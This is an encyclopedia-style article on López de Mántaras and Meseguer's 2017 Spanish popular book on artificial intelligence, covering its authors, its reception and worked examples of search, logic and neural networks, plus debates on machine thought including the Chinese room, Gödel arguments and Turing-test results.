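# "Inteligencia artificial" (2017) by Ramon López de Mántaras and Pedro Meseguer

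## The book, its authors and its readers

*Inteligencia artificial* (2017), by Ramon López de Mántaras and Pedro Meseguer, is a popular introduction in Spanish to artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to make machines do things that require intelligence when people do them. Both authors were researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA), near Barcelona, which belongs to Spain's national research council, the Consejo Superior de Investigaciones Científicas (CSIC). CSIC published the book with the Madrid publisher Los Libros de la Catarata as number 87 in their series "¿Qué sabemos de?" ("What do we know about?").

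The book is short, at 157 pages including a three-page bibliography at the end, and has black-and-white illustrations. A Nicaraguan library's record lists the e-book at 161 pages, probably because the cataloguer counted covers and blank leaves differently. The book has four ISBNs, apparently one per publisher for each format, and a Chilean library's record of the e-book lists two of them.

According to CSIC's page *What do we know about…?*, CSIC scientists write the series as short, affordable texts that bring the current state of important research topics to a wide audience. ("Affordable" may translate *asequible*, which can also mean easy to follow.) The partnership with Catarata has produced two further collections, Divulgación and Debates, and according to CSIC's *Scientific Outreach Books* the volumes are sold in the main bookshops and have led to talks, blog posts and book clubs. Two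 of the collections, "¿Qué sabemos de?" and Divulgación, also led to a cycle of public lectures, *What Do We Know About...?*. Together these two collections have more than 127 books, according to CSIC's page on the lectures. López de Mántaras and Meseguer were therefore writing to a house format, for people who might also pick up a volume on plant ecology or cosmology in the same series.

The publisher's description opens by asking whether it is possible to build intelligent machines and whether the brain is a machine. According to the publisher, great thinkers have worked on both questions for centuries, and the development of AI has brought the questions together, because researchers now use the same concepts, techniques and experiments to design intelligent machines and to study the nature of the mind. The publisher describes the ultimate goal as a machine with general intelligence similar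 to a human's, and considers this as difficult as explaining the origin of life or of the universe. The ending is modest for a publisher's blurb and doesn't promise that the goal is near. The publisher writes that we still know little about the brain, but that we are on a path that treats it as a computational system, and that the search for computational models that could reproduce its workings has begun.

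Besides this description, the account of the book's contents relies on a column by the physicist Jorge Wagensberg and one reader's review. López de Mántaras (2018) covers similar ground at much greater length in *Passat, present i futur de la intel·ligència artificial*, a lecture setting out his view of the field. He read it on 19 February 2018, on becoming a full member of the Institut d'Estudis Catalans, the Catalan academy. Its opening nearly repeats the publisher's description in Catalan. In the lecture, however, he says the two questions have merged "for many researchers", a qualification missing from the description, and he calls the concepts and techniques "similar" where the description has "the same".

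López de Mántaras most likely wrote both passages, or at least reworked one into the other. The dates are consistent with this, since the cataloguing card in the printed lecture is dated 19 December 2017, so he had the text ready in the same year the book came out. But one shared paragraph is weak evidence about the remaining 150 or so pages. The lecture is his alone, so it is good evidence of what he thought a few months after the book's publication, but only a hint of what he and Meseguer had agreed to print.

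### The authors

López de Mántaras, born in 1952, came to AI through physics. He took a doctorate in physics at the Paul Sabatier University in Toulouse, then a master's degree in computer science at Berkeley and a doctorate in the same subject at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya. *Ramon López de Mántaras*, a profile in the popular science magazine Mètode, lists his research topics as reasoning by analogy, learning techniques for humanoid robots, and AI applied to music, and credits him with around 300 scientific papers. The teachers he thanked in his lecture included Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to a degree.

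Music is part of López de Mántaras's research. In the lecture he described PRAISE, a European project he took part in, which built an online platform for music students. A student uploads a composition or a recording, and software agents, tutors and other students comment on it. An agent might, for example, praise a modulation and suggest moving everything in bars 5 to 8 up a major third.

Both authors worked at IIIA-CSIC. The biographical note to López de Mántaras's article *El traje nuevo de la inteligencia artificial* describes him as the institute's founder and former director. He was still director when Mètode published its profile. By June 2019, when CSIC announced a public debate titled *De los robots autónomos a la automatización del trabajo* with López de Mántaras as one of the speakers, Carles Sierra was director.

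Meseguer has degrees in physics and computer science and a doctorate from the same Catalan university. According to *Pedro Meseguer*, a profile in the city magazine Barcelona Metròpolis, his fields are constraint reasoning and heuristic search, and he is a Fellow of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence.

A constraint problem consists of a set of variables, the values each may take, and rules about which values can go together. In a school timetable, for example, each lesson needs a room and an hour, and no teacher can be in two rooms at once. The number of possible combinations grows too fast with the size of the school for a program to try them all, so much of the research is about discarding large blocks of them early. Heuristic search is used for related problems, such as finding a route or a winning move, where a program can't examine every possibility. It estimates how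 promising each one is to decide where to look first. Meseguer taught graduate courses on heuristic search, including search in games and search with limited memory, according to his older home page at IIIA-CSIC. He had also worked on validating knowledge-based systems, which are programs that hold an expert's knowledge in explicit form.

At CSIC he has headed a research group listed on the council's website as both *Lógica, razonamiento y búsqueda heurística* and *Logic and Reasoning*. The group models reasoning mathematically and designs algorithms for constraint problems and for satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make it true. In a list of areas where machines had far outdone people by 2018, López de Mántaras put solving logical formulas with many variables first, ahead of chess and Go.

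All this places Meseguer firmly in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit symbols and processes them with logic and search. López de Mántaras is harder to place because he has worked on robots that learn. Neither man's profile mentions neural networks, the technology behind most of the AI the public has since come to know.

### Specific, general, weak and strong AI

To follow what López de Mántaras and Meseguer thought about the field's prospects, readers need to distinguish four terms that people often mix up. "Specific" and "general" concern how wide a machine's abilities are, while "weak" and "strong" concern whether it has a mind.

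Specific AI is a system that performs well in one narrow domain. López de Mántaras gave the example of a program that plays chess at grandmaster level but can't play draughts, a much simpler game. Draughts needs a separate program. A human chess player can use what she knows of chess to play draughts well within minutes. General AI would have this human ability to apply knowledge from one task to another.

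The philosopher John Searle introduced the distinction between weak and strong AI in a critical article in 1980. Weak AI covers programs that perform tasks or simulate mental functions without being minds. It includes psychologists' computer models, such as a program written to test an idea about how people reason deductively, even if the program works quite differently from the brain. Strong AI is the thesis, which Searle rejected, that a suitably programmed computer would be a mind and not only simulate one.

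It is tempting to treat general and strong AI as the same thing, and López de Mántaras warned against it. All strong AI would be general, he argued, but general AI need not be strong, since a machine might show intelligence across the whole human range and still not be a mind. His position leaves these combinations:

| | Without a mind (weak) | With a mind (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow domain (specific) | Every AI system built by 2018 | Ruled out |
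| Human breadth (general) | Possible in principle | What Searle argued against |

The "ruled out" cell depends on what one means by a mind. López de Mántaras took strong AI to require a computer that could think just as a human being does, and human intelligence is general, so strong AI must be general too. Someone who thinks a bee has a very small mind would have less reason to accept that a machine with a mind must have general intelligence. This hardly matters for the book, because the goal in the publisher's description is explicitly a general intelligence of the human type.

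In a 2023 article of his own, also called *Inteligencia artificial*, Meseguer defined weak and strong AI in much the same way. He only reported a disagreement about how strong AI relates to general AI. Some researchers treat them as equivalent, while others hold that strong AI implies general AI but not the reverse. He added that technologists had paid the matter little attention and were more comfortable calling their work weak AI and staying out of abstruse discussions.

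Wagensberg confirms that the book separates weak from strong AI. It is unclear whether it also makes the point about general AI without a mind. López de Mántaras cared about that point at the time, since the abstract of *Towards artificial intelligence* (2018), an article he submitted in December 2017, begins with the same two distinctions.

### What readers made of it

There is little record of how the book was received. The most favourable notice came from Wagensberg, who taught physics at the University of Barcelona and discussed the book in part of his 2018 column "¿Puede pensar una máquina?" ("Can a machine think?") in Mètode. He called it an excellent way into the discipline. This was one sentence in a single-page column, most of which covered the history of thinking machines and his own doubts about them, which he explained using an argument from Gödel's theorem that the authors had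 cited. His verdict still has some value because, as a scientist from another field, he was close to the reader the series is meant to reach. But Mètode was a friendly venue, since its sister research journal published López de Mántaras's article in the same year.

The only other known review is by a reader named Rafael, who wrote on the e-book service Nextory in December 2023 that the book was too technical for beginners and tilted towards symbolic AI. The two known reviewers therefore disagree about whether this introductory book suits beginners. No newspaper reviews, sales figures or second edition are known.

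The clearest sign that the book is still used is a university course taught by one of its authors. Meseguer teaches Introduction to AI, a compulsory three-credit course in the first semester of the artificial intelligence degree at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). The bibliography in the 2023/24 course guide, UAB's *Introducción a la IA* (2023), has two items, *Inteligencia artificial* and the fourth edition (2020) of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the standard textbook of the field. Because Meseguer is assigning his own book, the listing is weak evidence of its merits, but it does show that he still thinks the book usable.

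Meseguer has kept the list unchanged ever since, in UAB's *Introducción a la IA* (2024), UAB's *Introduction to AI* (2025) and the guide for 2026/27, UAB's *Introduction to AI* (2026). In that last guide, he added a unit on computer vision, which includes diffusion, a method for generating images, and put large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, under natural language. Both books on the list came out before ChatGPT, so for the newest topics first-year students must presumably rely on the lectures and the articles that the guide promises. The teaching is in English, but the shorter of the two books is in Spanish.

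The book is available more widely than its reviews would suggest. Besides the libraries in Chile and Nicaragua, it is in the Central American universities' shared catalogue and in the digital library of Paraguay's national science council. The Chilean and Nicaraguan records link to the e-book platform eLibro, and the Paraguayan one to its competitor Digitalia. Libraries commonly subscribe to such platforms in bulk, so these records show that students in those countries can open the book, but not necessarily that any librarian chose it or that anyone has read it.

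Scholarly citations are also hard to find, which is normal for a popular book. Even López de Mántaras and Meseguer didn't cite it where they might have. López de Mántaras gave about thirty references in his lecture, including his own 2016 chapter on AI and the arts, but left out the book he had just published. Meseguer ended his 2023 article, another introduction for the general public, with seven suggestions for further reading. They include Russell and Norvig's book but not his own, although he assigned both to his students that year.

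López de Mántaras later wrote another book for general readers, *100 cosas que hay que saber sobre inteligencia artificial* (2024), instead of revising the 2017 one. He wrote it without Meseguer and published it with Lectio, a different publisher.

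## How the book explains artificial intelligence

Neither the publisher's description nor the library catalogues list the book's chapters. The closest thing to an outline is the syllabus of the first-year course for which Meseguer assigns the book. In UAB's 2023/24 guide, the course opens with a short history of AI, then covers search, logic, learning, natural language, robotics and ethics, in that order. Meseguer was teaching this syllabus six years after the book came out, and the book may follow another order.

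The course starts with symbolic AI, giving a unit each to logical reasoning and heuristic search, which López de Mántaras called the two pillars of that approach in his 2018 lecture. The learning unit comes later and covers both symbolic methods and neural networks. The small worked examples that follow illustrate the techniques and don't come from the book.

### Search

A program that plays a board game has to choose a move without knowing how its opponent will answer. The standard method, minimax, assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the program can play A or B, and scores the resulting positions so that higher numbers are better for itself. The opponent has two replies to A, worth 3 and 5, and two replies to B, worth 2 and 9. The program values each move by its lower score, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. It plays A, because it would get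 the 9 only if the opponent made a mistake.

In his 2023 article, Meseguer traces this method to a chess program that the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1948. Turing had no access to a computer, so he tested the program in a game against a friend, working out its moves with pencil and paper.

The number of possible continuations grows very fast, a problem researchers call the combinatorial explosion. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. After four turns, two by each side, there are 35 × 35 × 35 × 35 = 1,500,625 possible sequences. A machine that checks a million sequences a second would need a second and a half to check them all. Searching eight turns ahead would take it 26 days, and twelve turns more than 100,000 years. A machine 35 times as fast could search only one turn further in the same time.

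Chess programs therefore look only a certain number of turns ahead and estimate how good each resulting position is. A crude estimate might count 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and 1 for a pawn. This is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually helps but is sometimes wrong. For example, a player who is a queen ahead may be about to get checkmated.

Programs can also skip moves that can't affect the decision. In the small example, once the program has calculated that A is worth 3 and that one reply to B is worth 2, it can ignore the other reply to B, because B can't be worth more than 2 whatever that reply is worth. Unlike the heuristic, this shortcut never changes the answer.

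The combinatorial explosion damaged the field. According to Meseguer, most programs of the 1950s and 1960s were demonstrations on small problems, such as answering simple questions about one season of a baseball league. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had failed to reach its grand objectives and that its methods worked poorly on problems of realistic size. Research stopped at all but three British universities, and the discouragement spread to the rest of Europe and the United States.

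Search recovered, most famously in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. Kasparov had won their match a year earlier. Between the matches, Deep Blue's developers added a library of openings and endgames, so stored knowledge replaced some of the search.

Evolutionary computation is another way to look for good solutions when there are too many to check. A program starts with a population of candidate solutions, each coded as a string of digits. For a school timetable, each digit might represent whether a lesson is in the morning or the afternoon. The program keeps the better candidates and combines them to make new ones. For example, joining the first half of 110010 to the second half of 001111 gives 110111. The program may also mutate a string by flipping a digit at random. Some researchers in the early 1960s hoped to produce intelligent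 programs this way. López de Mántaras considered the approach very limited for that purpose, though excellent for optimisation problems.

### Logic and expert systems

Logic lets a program draw conclusions that nobody has typed in. For example, a program might be given the rule that every whale is a mammal and the fact that Moby Dick is a whale. In predicate logic, the rule is written ∀x (Whale(x) → Mammal(x)), or "for every x, if x is a whale, then x is a mammal". The program substitutes Moby Dick for x and, because the condition holds, adds a new fact, Mammal(Moby Dick). Propositional logic is simpler and has no variables such as x. It treats "Moby Dick is a whale" as a single unit that is true or false, so the program would need a separate rule for each whale.

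Expert systems, which flourished in the 1980s, applied this kind of reasoning to practical problems. Their builders interviewed a specialist and wrote down what she knew as rules. For Meseguer they were the culmination of the symbolic approach, because knowledge about a subject greatly reduces the number of possibilities a program has to search. A toy system for car repairs might contain two rules:

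1. If the headlights don't come on, the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and more than five years old, replace it.

The program can chain these rules forwards. Given dead headlights and a six-year-old battery, it concludes from the first rule that the battery is flat, and from the second that the driver should replace it. It can also chain them backwards, starting from whether to replace the battery. Under the second rule, that depends on whether the battery is flat, which under the first rule depends on the headlights, so the program should ask about them. In larger systems, rules about the rules ("metarules") could keep the program close to the order in which the expert had explained her reasoning.

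Dead headlights don't prove that the battery is flat, because the bulbs may have burned out. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, handled this kind of uncertainty by giving each rule a number for how certain it was. If the first car rule has a certainty of 0.8 and the second 0.9, the advice to replace the battery has a certainty of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Meseguer notes that MYCIN's numbers were purely empirical, with no theory behind them. Fuzzy logic, which had a theoretical basis, was an alternative for vague conditions such as "the battery is old".

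Two rules are easy to maintain, but if the garage starts repairing electric cars, which have a large battery for the motor and usually a small one for the lights, somebody has to reread every rule that mentions "the battery" and decide which one it means. Because one rule's conclusion is another rule's condition, a correction in one place can change the advice somewhere else. With thousands of rules, this becomes very expensive. According to Meseguer, who had worked on the problem, the tools for checking a set of rules were complicated or didn't exist. Doctors also often distrusted the medical systems, even though a rule-based program can list the steps that led to its advice. By the end of the 1980s, the excitement had given way to disappointment.

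### Artificial neurons

In connectionist AI, researchers connect many simple units and let useful behaviour emerge from their joint activity, rather than writing down what an expert knows. The basic unit goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a simplified model of a nerve cell. As López de Mántaras describes it, the artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and produces a 1 if the sum is above a fixed threshold and a 0 otherwise.

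Take a neuron with inputs 1, 0 and 1, weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and a threshold of 0.7. The sum is

1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.8

which is above 0.7, so the output is 1. If the third input were 0, the sum would be 0.5 and the output 0.

Learning means changing the weights. Suppose the correct output for the inputs 1, 0 and 1 was 0, so the neuron's output was wrong. A simple training rule lowers the weight of every input that was on, say by 0.1. The first weight becomes 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the third becomes 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, while the second stays at 0.4 because its input was 0. The sum is now 0.6 and the output is 0. A real program repeats such corrections over many examples, since fixing one answer can make another wrong.

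Turing had a different idea of how a network might learn. In 1948 he wrote "Intelligent Machinery", a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that wasn't published until 1969. López de Mántaras spent a good part of his lecture on it. Turing's A-type machine consisted of simple units connected at random, each of which multiplied its inputs, all 0s and 1s, and subtracted the result from 1. A unit with two inputs produced a 0 only when both were 1. This network couldn't learn, so Turing added a switch to each connection and called the result a B-type machine. An outside teacher would open and close the switches until the network did its task. He didn't propose a procedure for the hard part, deciding which switches to change.

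The same report described P-type machines, which were modified Turing machines rather than networks. A Turing machine is Turing's theoretical model of a computer. A P-type machine had an incomplete set of rules, which a teacher would complete through rewards and punishments. López de Mántaras saw this as anticipating reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

Shortly after Turing's death in 1954, researchers showed that networks like his B-type machines could learn to separate two classes of examples, provided the classes are linearly separable. With two inputs, this means that a straight line can divide the examples when they are plotted as points. A single artificial neuron has the same limitation. For example, no choice of weights lets it model a staircase light that has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Each switch alone must bring the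 neuron's sum above the threshold, and the threshold can't be negative, because the light must stay off when both switches are down. Both switches together then produce an even larger sum, so the neuron turns the light on when it should be off.

Adding a layer of neurons between input and output, called a hidden layer, solves the problem. One hidden neuron responds if at least one switch is up, and another only if both are. The output neuron gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 0.5. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of simple networks in *Perceptrons*, and research slowed. It revived in the 1980s with hidden layers and, as Meseguer recounts, a modern version of backpropagation. This algorithm starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers, calculating how to change each weight to reduce the error.

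These networks were good at classifying examples, but they had some of the same weaknesses as expert systems. Adding new knowledge was awkward and usually meant retraining the network. Their answers were also harder to explain than those of expert systems, because what the networks had learned was spread over all the weights.

### Was the book too formal and too symbolic?

Rafael, the Nextory reviewer, wrote that the book's frequent use of logical and computational formalisms would be hard to follow for readers new to them and tedious for anyone who wanted a lighter introduction. He also objected to the book's emphasis on symbolic AI because the field had moved to neural networks. He still recommended it to readers who want a deep, technical study of the symbolic approach. He cites no chapters or examples, so it is hard to tell how heavy the formalism is.

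The complaint about style is believable. A line like the whale formula is routine for a logic researcher but enough to make some newcomers close the book. Such formulas might also explain why Wagensberg liked the book better, since they wouldn't bother a physicist. Meseguer could write without them. In his 2023 article, he promises an introduction that anyone can understand, with no formal expressions, and he keeps that promise over seven pages of history, methods and social questions. It is not known whether the book's reception had anything to do with this.

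The complaint about balance is partly unfair, because Rafael was comparing a book from 2017 with the AI of 2023. But neural networks were not new in 2017. AlexNet, a network with many layers, had won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, and in 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. López de Mántaras knew this, and in the abstract of the article he submitted in December 2017 he credited the analysis of large amounts of data with "spectacular progress".

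Even so, López de Mántaras's 2018 lecture explains a single neuron and Turing's networks in some detail but says little about how a deep network works. It describes symbolic AI as the dominant model "until very recently", a phrase he repeated in his 2024 book, when it was hard to justify. If the 2017 book has a similar balance, Rafael was right that it is unbalanced, and its publication date only partly excuses this.

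There was a good case for teaching symbolic methods anyway. According to Meseguer, they still dominated reasoning, planning and the handling of uncertainty in 2023, while neural networks dominated learning, vision and language. He also doubted that deep learning could take over problems such as finding the best route among many stops. In one experiment he cites, a trained network solved such a problem twenty times faster than the usual methods, but its routes were only close to the best.

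Meseguer's article has a section on the "disruptive methods" of the previous decade, starting with word embeddings. These represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings have similar lists. A network learns the numbers by predicting a word from its neighbours. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result very close to the numbers for "queen". Earlier researchers had tried to write down such relations one by one.

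Meseguer then turns to deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. In a network that recognises faces, the lower layers respond to line segments and arcs, and higher layers combine these until some neuron responds to a whole face. Backpropagation used to fail in such networks because its corrections faded after a few layers. One remedy was to train one layer at a time. A small network learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer with fewer neurons, which forces that layer to form a compact description of the input. Researchers then discard the output layer, use the compact description as input for the next small network, and repeat the process. He presents this as the way to build deep networks, but AlexNet had already shown that all the layers could learn together from labelled images.

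The article also covers generative adversarial networks, invented in 2014, in which one network produces fake images and another classifies images as real or fake. Training corrects the second network's weights after each mistake, and the first network's weights each time the second detects a fake. After enough rounds, the fakes can fool people too. All these methods existed before the 2017 book, so López de Mántaras and Meseguer could have included them.

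A reader in 2026 would most miss large language models, which the book could hardly have included. The transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, appeared only in 2017, the same year as the book, and ChatGPT followed in November 2022. By contrast, *La máquina que aprendió a hablar* ("The machine that learned to talk"), a CSIC public talk on the current state of AI, puts the workings of language models first.

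## Whether a machine can think

The publisher's description of *Inteligencia artificial*, reprinted by the bookseller Casa del Libro, treats the brain as a computational system whose workings a model might emulate. The word "emulate" leaves open whether a successful model would think or only behave as if it did.

In his 2018 lecture, López de Mántaras set the view of the brain as a computer alongside older comparisons. In the seventeenth century Descartes wondered whether a complicated mechanism of gears, pulleys and tubes could emulate thought. Two centuries later people compared the brain to a telephone system, because the connections looked like a network of nerves. The favourite comparison has changed with the technology, so the popularity of the current one is poor evidence that it is right. There is a stronger case for the computer than for the telephone, though, because Turing showed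 in 1936 that a single universal machine, given the right program, can do the work of any other computing machine. If what the brain does is computation, which is disputed, a computer with enough memory could do it too.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, proposed that a physical system that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for intelligent action. They called this the physical symbol system hypothesis.

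Such a system contains symbols, relations that combine them into larger structures, and procedures that create, change, store and compare them. In the whale example, "Whale" and "Moby Dick" are symbols, Whale(Moby Dick) is a structure, and the step that adds Mammal(Moby Dick) is a procedure. The system is physical because something has to carry the symbols, such as electronic circuits in a computer or networks of neurons in a person. According to the hypothesis, the material makes no difference as long as it can process symbols, just as a game of chess is the same on a wooden board or a screen.

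Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, not that a pocket calculator is intelligent. They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including people, will turn out to be a symbol system.

López de Mántaras insisted that the claim that a machine can think is an empirical hypothesis, which experiments have to verify or refute. He defined AI as the scientific field that tests whether a properly programmed computer can behave with general intelligence. A grandmaster-level chess program doesn't settle the matter, because its intelligence is limited to chess.

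One generally intelligent program would be strong evidence that symbol processing is sufficient for general intelligence, but no number of failures would refute this, since somebody might later write a better program. Whether symbol processing is necessary depends on how strictly one defines "symbol". López de Mántaras considered connectionist AI compatible with Newell and Simon's hypothesis, and in one sense it is, because neural networks run on digital computers that manipulate 0s and 1s. But a single weight in a network does not usually stand for whales as the symbol "Whale" does. Someone who thinks symbols must stand for things could treat a generally intelligent network as evidence against the hypothesis, while López de Mántaras could see it as support.

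Others think the material is decisive. Telos' essay *La inteligencia artificial y el «problema difícil» de la conciencia* argues that AI systems can't be conscious because they are not alive, and that without consciousness they can't really understand language or the world. In support, it claims that nobody can change a person's thinking without changing her brain, whereas software can change while the hardware stays the same. This is weak, because loading a program changes the physical state of the memory chips. Without that support, the argument rests on the premise that only living things can be conscious, which defenders of strong AI deny.

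### Searle's Chinese room

The hypothesis concerns intelligent action, so a machine could confirm it without having a mind. In his 1980 article "Minds, Brains, and Programs", Searle argued against strong AI, the thesis that the right program would be a mind.

He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English and boxes of Chinese characters, none of which he understands. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, which tells him which shapes to pass out, and the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. The argument then runs as follows:

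1. A computer program works on symbols by their form alone, without using their meaning.
2. The man in the room does everything that a computer running the program would do.
3. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding, and a computer doesn't understand Chinese merely because it runs this one.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the rule book and the notes he makes while following it. He is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand Chinese alone. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

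This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. A defender of the systems reply can say that the memorised program is a second system sharing his brain, and that he can't report what it understands. That sounds far-fetched, but the thought experiment is already far-fetched, because a man carrying out one step a second would need about 32 years for the billion steps that a modern processor can do in a second.

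The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland criticized the reliance on intuition with an analogy. A man in a dark room waves a magnet up and down. This produces electromagnetic waves, which are what light consists of, yet the room stays dark. He would be wrong to conclude that light can't be electromagnetic, because the frequency of his waves is far too low for him to see them. Similarly, Searle's room might seem to lack understanding because we are bad at picturing a process of that size. The analogy doesn't show that programs can understand, but it weakens the third step as a basis for a general conclusion.

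Searle also argued that simulating something doesn't reproduce it, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated calculation gives the right sum, so the question is whether thinking is more like a storm or a calculation. Liz Gutiérrez, in *Simulando a Searle*, objects that Searle's distinction depends on a very ambiguous use of "causal powers", the properties of brains that are supposed to produce minds. González Fernández also concludes that the Chinese room argument doesn't refute strong AI.

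In the lecture, López de Mántaras wrote that Searle "tries" to prove strong AI impossible, but didn't say whether Searle succeeds. He was blunter about existing machines, complaining in a 2020 magazine article that people were leaving important decisions to supposedly intelligent machines that understand absolutely nothing.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In his column in Mètode, Wagensberg reports that the book cites the physicist Roger Penrose, who used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that a computer will never think as humans do. Wagensberg states the theorem loosely, as the claim that any recursive theory of arithmetic is incomplete. It needs three conditions:

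- The theory is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- It is effectively axiomatised, meaning that a mechanical procedure can list its axioms, so that a computer could list everything it proves.
- It contains enough arithmetic, roughly the basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

For any such theory F, there is an arithmetical sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel's original proof of 1931 assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. Gödel coded sentences and proofs as numbers, which let him construct a sentence G that in effect means "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and so prove that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

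The Oxford philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961, and Penrose developed it from 1989. Suppose a program captures everything a human mathematician can prove about arithmetic. Its output corresponds to some theory F. F can't prove its own sentence G, but the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. So she can do something the program can't, which contradicts the assumption. Since the argument applies to any program, Lucas and Penrose concluded that the mind is not a computer. According to Gherab, in *Minds vs Machines*, they wanted to rule out AI that could even simulate the human mind. They went further than Searle, who allowed that a program might give perfect answers.

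The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that too, provided it includes a modest amount of mathematical induction. But F can't prove its own consistency, so the mathematician is ahead only if she knows that F is consistent. She may have good grounds for believing this of a small textbook theory. Here, though, F is supposed to describe her entire mathematical ability, and she could hardly survey such a program, let alone be sure that it never contradicts itself. Even Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, built a system for the foundations of arithmetic that was inconsistent, as Bertrand Russell informed him in 1902.

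Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can in principle establish beyond doubt. This reply compares machines with ideal mathematicians instead of actual people, and it still gives the ideal mathematician no proof that her own methods are consistent. Turing had made the related point in 1947 that theorems of this kind limit machines that never make mistakes, but imply nothing about how much intelligence a fallible machine might show. The argument from Gödel therefore fails to show that machines can't think, which leaves open whether they can.

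The book cites Penrose but may not agree with him, and Wagensberg doesn't report its conclusion. López de Mántaras probably did not accept Penrose's argument. If the argument worked, it would refute the physical symbol system hypothesis without any experiment, and he said in the lecture that nobody should reject the hypothesis a priori. In his 2024 book, he also describes humans as complex biomolecular machines, "but machines after all", and thinks it reasonable to suppose, as Turing did, that a universal machine could emulate human intelligence. Meseguer's view of Penrose is unknown.

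### Wagensberg on intuition

Wagensberg took Lucas's point to be that a human brain can break its own rules and a computer can't. In his own version, a machine can observe, understand and simulate, but it can't intuit. He defined intuition as a light contact between what one has already observed or understood and what one has not. He suggested that this lack of intuition may be why machines have no consciousness, don't fall in love and don't protest when unplugged.

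None of this follows from Gödel's theorem, which is about what theories can prove. The remark about rules also conflates a system's habits with the fixed rules that underlie them. A neural network can change how it plays a game by adjusting its weights, but it adjusts them according to a fixed learning procedure. A brain can also change its habits while its neurons presumably keep following the laws of physics.

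Wagensberg defined intuition as a brush between the observed and the unobserved, and by that definition some machines already had it when he wrote. AlphaGo used a neural network trained on earlier Go positions to suggest promising moves in new ones. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, it played a move that commentators at first suspected was a mistake. The network had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game.

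Wagensberg could reply that by "intuition" he meant the hunch a human player feels, not just a good guess. But then intuition requires consciousness, so he can't use a machine's lack of intuition to explain its lack of consciousness.

The weaker claim that machines of the time were far from human intuition was more defensible. Herrera, a specialist quoted by the science outreach foundation Fundación Descubre (2018), made the same claim, but he called giving machines such capacities one of AI's great challenges rather than an impossibility. In *Pensamiento, creatividad y máquinas*, Blanco Pérez likewise finds no reason in principle why a strong AI couldn't think creatively, though he reaches this conclusion by defining thinking and creativity as minimally as possible.

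### The Turing test

In 1950 Turing proposed a way to judge whether a machine is intelligent without asking what goes on inside it. López de Mántaras explained it in the lecture through a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has five minutes to work out which is which. The man pretends to be the woman, and he wins if the interrogator still can't tell them apart with more than 70% certainty. In the test a computer takes the man's place, and we call it intelligent if it makes the interrogator believe it is a person.

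This account merges Turing's criterion with a separate prediction he made. As *Who are you?* (2026) explains, the criterion was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as in the game with a man and a woman. The five minutes and the 70% come from his prediction that, around the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying a machine correctly.

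López de Mántaras added that no program had passed the Turing test, and that AI researchers had put little effort into trying. Whether one has passed depends on the standard used. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot had passed because it had fooled a third of the judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. That met the level Turing had predicted, but most of the judges weren't fooled.

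His main objection was that the test covers, at most, mental processes that people can put into words. A robot that has to recognise what it sees and touches, or find its way around a room full of people, needs abilities that a typed conversation doesn't measure. He wanted a set of tests covering the whole range of intelligence. In the 2024 book he added that the test measures skill at deception more than intelligence, and he repeated that no program had passed it.

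That statement was soon out of date. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported results first released in 2025. Each interrogator chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to decide which was the human. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students at the University of California San Diego and others recruited online. The researchers told the models to adopt a persona with a particular character and writing style, and also tested the two strongest models without one. The table uses the figures in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, and the last column is the remainder.

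| Program | Interrogators who chose it as the human | Interrogators who were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% | 64% |
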